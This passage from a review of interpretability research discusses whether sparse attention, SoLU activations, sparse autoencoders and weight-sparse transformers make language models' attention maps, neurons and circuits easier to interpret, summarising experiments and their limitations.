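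Sparse attention maps can still contain sinks, and a head that puts all its weight on one uninformative token produces a compact but misleading map.

### Do sparse weights identify the influential words?

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether sparsity makes attention a better guide to the input. They trained a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads text in both directions) and a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb and SST) and the topic of newsgroup posts (20News).

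They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient measure estimates how much a small change to the word's vector would affect the output, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They then compared the ranking by importance with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the comparison for the internal vectors that the attention step averages. The table shows the results for the gradient measure.

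| Model and attention | Words: IMDb | Words: 20News | Words: SST | Internal vectors: IMDb | Internal vectors: 20News | Internal vectors: SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

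Sparsemax attention was a better guide than softmax attention to the important internal vectors in five of six cases. Part of the improvement comes from the zero weights, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the average and so tends to rank last in both attention and importance. For the input words, the correlation between attention and importance fell in four of six cases. When importance was measured by leave-one-out, the correlation rose in three cases and fell in three. These results are good evidence that sparsity didn't make attention a more faithful guide to the input, but weaker evidence that it made attention less faithful.

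The results for words and internal vectors differ because each internal vector already mixes information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words influenced each vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. In the review "The plot was not good", a weight of zero at "not" shows only that the head did not use the vector at that position. The word may still have influenced the label through the vector at "good".

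Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention encourages a network to mix words more, but this measure doesn't support that. It was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons.

Another experiment shows how easily a network can move information between positions. Researchers trained models to have attention weights as different as possible from those of an ordinary model. When the BiLSTM had to keep the ordinary model's other parameters, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a model from scratch, it stayed at 90%. Two models can therefore be equally accurate and have very different attention maps.

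The study isn't conclusive. Its models were small, and neither importance measure is a perfect standard. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in 2019 that a low correlation with such measures doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. Meister and colleagues acknowledge a contrary result from Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made their own measure more useful for explaining decisions.

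### Removing connections throughout the model

Making attention sparse in every layer may help if the main problem is that tokens mix before the attention step being examined. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this by fine-tuning a trained model. They keep softmax but give each connection between two tokens a binary gate whose probability of being open depends on the query and key. Fine-tuning closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to a chosen target.

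In GPT-2, 0.22% of connections remained and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the larger OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. For a 64-token text, 0.22% is fewer than ten connections per head. Entmax would need at least 64, because every token must attend to at least one token. The gates let a token attend to nothing, so a blank row in the map means the head contributed nothing for that token.

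Draye and colleagues judged the result by intervening on the model, not just by looking at its attention maps. They ran GPT-2 on a prompt that required it to copy a letter and on an altered prompt that led to a wrong answer. They swapped in each head's activation from the altered prompt and ranked the heads by how much this changed the output. They then counted how many of the top heads they needed to reproduce 90% of the preference for the right answer. This took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On other tasks, across both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

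This is stronger evidence than an attention map that is easy to read, because the remaining heads have been shown to affect the answer. But it applies to the fine-tuned model, which may not solve the task the same way as the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's drawback. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

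Their experiments measure circuit size, so they don't show whether models without sinks have more faithful attention maps. To test that, researchers could train matched models with and without a sink logit or output gates, delete input words one at a time, and check how well each model's attention weights predict the change in its output. They could then repeat the comparison with the weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors. If the ordinary softmax model does just as well in this second comparison, its sinks only made the map harder to read, and a reader could correct for them without retraining the model.

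## Does SoLU make neurons easier to interpret?

A transformer's hidden layers, also called MLP layers, process each token separately. Many neurons in these layers are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers can try to separate the features of a trained model, or they can design a model whose features are less mixed. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took the second approach in 2022 with SoLU.

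SoLU is a modification of GeLU, an activation function that many transformers use. GeLU multiplies a neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), so the output depends on that neuron alone. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

### Why SoLU should discourage superposition

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If one neuron represents a feature by itself, the layer's inputs might be (4, 0, 0, 0). The first softmax weight is 0.95, so SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged. If the feature is spread evenly over the neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), every softmax weight is 0.25, so SoLU returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

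The difference remains when both features start out equally strong. The vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have length 4, but SoLU shortens the first to 1 and the second only to 3.8. Training therefore favors giving an important feature its own neuron.

Strong neurons also suppress weak ones, an effect neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024), so the smaller values go from a quarter of the larger ones to about an eightieth. This suppression works against superposition, because a feature spread over many neurons depends partly on small activations.

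### The rating experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in their activation function and an extra LayerNorm in the SoLU models. The smallest models had one layer, and the largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. They randomly sampled 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, 600 in all.

Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they typically looked at 20 text passages in which it was highly active, with the active tokens highlighted. They had one to two minutes to find a rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. If they found one, they marked the neuron as interpretable.

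In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% with GeLU to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer models, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from 20 to 25 neurons out of 60. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The result for the smaller models is more reliable because the gap was similar at all four sizes.

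Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize. Depth may also weaken the effect of SoLU itself.

SoLU helped the researchers find neurons with clear roles. In a one-layer model, one neuron responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A neuron in such a shallow model affects the output logits almost directly, so they could check their interpretation by looking at which tokens the neuron made more likely. These were irregular mixtures of upper and lower case, like those in base64. In larger models, they found early neurons that responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron that responded to numbers used to count people. Before SoLU, they had made almost no progress in interpreting the first MLP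 layer of any model.

### How LayerNorm changes the picture

SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this drop. With it, a SoLU model performed like an ordinary model of 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%. The rating experiment used SoLU models with this extra layer, but the raters saw the activations from before it.

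The extra LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator:

1. Softmax divides every exponential in the layer by the same sum, S, so each SoLU output is x × exp(x)/S.
2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation.
3. Dividing every output by S also divides the mean and the standard deviation by S, so S has no effect on the result.

Therefore

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

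where LN stands for LayerNorm. The later layers receive the same values as they would if each neuron had computed x × exp(x) without regard to the others. Apart from rounding errors, training is the same too.

LayerNorm can also enlarge the activations that SoLU has shrunk. For the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0), SoLU returns about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm, ignoring its learned scale and offset, turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1). The stronger inputs (4, 4, 0, 0) give the same result. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look weak in the SoLU outputs and still reach the next layer at full strength.

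Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models use this route to "smuggle" features past SoLU. They suggest that features with their own neurons dominate a layer whenever they are active. Features spread over many neurons then have a large effect only when no dominant feature is active.

To check this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and the author knew which examples were which, but the result is what smuggling would produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, which is an argument for constraining the whole network.

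The recovery in performance is some evidence for superposition. If ordinary models benefit from packing in extra features, that would help explain why performance fell so much with a function that discouraged packing and improved with a layer that made it possible again.

SoLU and GeLU models may also represent information differently even when they perform equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared them by model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a linear layer. Joining a SoLU model's early layers to a GeLU model's later layers raised the loss more than the reverse, and both combinations did worse than joining two GeLU models. According to the paper, tests on downstream tasks do not easily reveal these differences.

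### Strong activations are an incomplete guide

After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. It relies on a neuron's strongest activations, which show only whether the neuron has a single meaning when it is very active. If a neuron responded strongly to base64 and weakly to Korean text and academic citations, raters would see only base64 and mark it as interpretable. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning when strongly active would usually have a single meaning when weakly active too. Later experiments made them doubt this, especially for architectures designed to make strong activations interpretable. They now consider the measure a poor guide for choosing architectures.

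The problem also affects work that builds on SoLU. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an automatic method for interpreting neurons and calls a SoLU model an ideal test bed because more of its neurons represent a single feature. The method starts from the 20 training examples that activate a neuron most, so it too could miss what the neuron does at lower activations.

### Activation functions in toy models

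Researchers can observe superposition directly in small artificial networks because the features are known in advance. The informal blog post *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* trained networks to compress ten features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. It compared ReLU, GeLU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and SoLU.

SoLU networks showed superposition no matter how often the features were active. Tanh networks showed almost none, and mostly kept the most important features and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, GeLU and SiLU networks gave more features their own dimension than ReLU networks did. In a larger version of the experiment, with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the SoLU and sigmoid networks packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rarely active.

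This is weak evidence against SoLU in language models. The toy networks apply the activation function to their ten outputs, while the superposition occurs in the five hidden values, which have no activation function. SoLU is also badly suited to reproducing independent numbers. It needs an input of about 1.5 at one position to output 0.5 there and zero at the other nine, but an input of 5 at every position to output 0.5 at all ten. Another informal exploration of such networks found less superposition with SoLU than with ReLU when features were very rare, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

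### Why one active neuron can have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a more basic obstacle to SoLU's approach. In models trained so that only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. This constraint rules out superposition, since no two neurons can jointly represent anything.

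Their explanation is that cross-entropy can reward such neurons. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly for A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
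- If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss than a neuron with one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce language models in which each neuron has a single meaning, and turned to analysing ordinary models after training.

### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

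A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a short list of active units. Bricken and colleagues used this formula:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f is the activation of the corresponding unit, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the f values with a linear layer and a ReLU. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, which keeps most of them at zero. The squared error doesn't reward units with several meanings the way cross-entropy can.

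The autoencoders were trained on 8 billion sets of activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They had between 512 and 131,072 units, and the main analysis used one with 4,096. One of its units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

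To avoid the weakness of the SoLU ratings, Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly from the full range of activation strengths. One author scored 412 samples from 162 autoencoder units and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. The median for autoencoder units was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

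Units still responded less specifically when they were weakly active. When the Arabic unit was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, compared with 98% at its highest levels. The autoencoder also missed part of what the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. The largest autoencoder raised this to 94.5%, but it has 32 times as many units to interpret.

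### What each selection function assumes

An autoencoder also needs a function that decides which units are active, and this choice affects which concepts it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compared four designs:

| Design | Which units are active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | those with a positive score | a flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
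| JumpReLU | those with a score above a learned threshold | the same |
| Top-k | the k units with the highest scores | concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of units |
| SpaDE | those that receive weight from sparsemax | concepts lie at a distance from each other |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which gives each unit a reference point. It computes the squared distance from the input to each point, multiplies these distances by a scaling factor, and applies sparsemax to their negatives. If the scaled squared distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, sparsemax takes −0.1, −0.5 and −2 and returns (0.7, 0.3, 0). The number of active units can vary from one input to the next. Like harmonic loss, SpaDE uses distances instead of dot products.

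SpaDE also represents the strength of a concept differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes autoencoders that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. In the first kind, doubling a unit's value doubles its contribution along its direction. In the second kind, which includes SpaDE, the weights sum to one, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of the points and lies between them.

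Hindupur and colleagues first tested the designs on artificial clusters in two dimensions. They measured how well a single unit matched a cluster using the F1 score, which is 1 if the unit is active for every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. Top-k did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

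Another test used five clusters that varied along different numbers of dimensions, from 6 to 126. Top-k explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small value of k suited all five. SpaDE's units matched single classes best in a test on activations from a vision model shown photographs from ten classes, with perfect scores for a few classes, such as tench and French horn.

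Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general. Its units can become too specialized, and their tests mostly used concepts that never occur together. Real text often involves several concepts at once. For example, a sentence can be in German, be about music and contain a joke. A method that sorts photographs into classes well may do worse at separating concepts that overlap like this.

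### Models with few connections

More recent attempts to build interpretable models limit the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each neuron has few input and output connections, it is difficult for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

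The OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron in it detects an opening quotation mark, another tells the two types apart, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

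Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The model decides how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. If the model works this way, it should treat a long nested list as unnested. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence than a rater's judgement that a neuron looks clear.

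A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. Some neurons in the circuits still have several roles, especially in more complex tasks. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. By changing one value in the sparse model, they changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark.

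A small circuit may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the full model computes its answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit can take any value they have in the training data instead of being fixed at their average.

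Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To pass, the program had to cover no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only in the places it covered also had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%.

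The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed, first on one new sample of text and then under a stricter test with ten new samples.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

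The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the stricter test, the sparse model's weights were about six times as likely to pass as the other model's. But about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights failed, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

### Competition, sparsity or the measure?

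SoLU was originally designed to make neurons compete, but the softmax denominator can't explain what the models learned, because LayerNorm cancels it. LayerNorm creates a different kind of competition by fixing the spread of the layer's outputs, so when one value is very large, the others must be small. The function x × exp(x) strengthens this effect because it rises steeply. An input of 4 gives a value about 80 times as large as an input of 1 does.

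Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm alone may therefore provide a good part of the benefit, though the estimated share is based on 60 neurons and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The softmax denominator may still have influenced the ratings, because it affects which passages count as a neuron's strongest. In a four-neuron layer, a neuron with an input of 4 has a SoLU output of 3.8 if the other three are at zero, but only 1 if they are also at 4. Raters would therefore mostly see passages where the neuron dominates its layer, and its meaning may be clearest in those. Ranking passages by x × exp(x), without the denominator, would give both cases the same value. If SoLU neurons then looked less interpretable, part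 of the original gain came from how the researchers selected the examples.

The autoencoder results don't isolate the effect of competition either. Top-k and sparsemax both make units compete, yet top-k did poorly where SpaDE, which uses sparsemax, did well. SpaDE also uses distances and a different training penalty, and any of these differences could explain its advantage.

Sparsity has better support as an explanation, but its effect depends on what is sparse. The models with one active neuron had the sparsest possible activations, yet their neurons still had several meanings. Gao and colleagues found that limiting the number of active neurons in models with sparse weights helped somewhat, but limiting it too much worsened the tradeoff between ability and interpretability. Sparse weights also made activations sparser, even when activations weren't directly constrained. According to the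 post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights are preferable because they guarantee that few parts of the model interact and rule out interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features overlap.

Interpretability scores depend heavily on how they are measured. Raters who saw only strong activations judged about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable, whereas the median neuron scored 0 when Bricken and colleagues sampled the full range, though in a different model. Raters also differed when they saw the same passages. One of the three SoLU raters accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. That rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. In the study of single weights, switching the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to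 about 30 percentage points. The sparse models ranked above the ordinary ones in every version, so the choice of measure doesn't account for their advantage. No comparable test has covered SoLU's full range of activations.

Some of the difficulty with interpreting ordinary neurons may also have come from the methods researchers used to study them. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the units of sparse autoencoders. A few neurons can therefore account for a behaviour without any change to the architecture. A neuron can still have more than one meaning, since the same neuron can belong to a small circuit for arithmetic and to another for French grammar.
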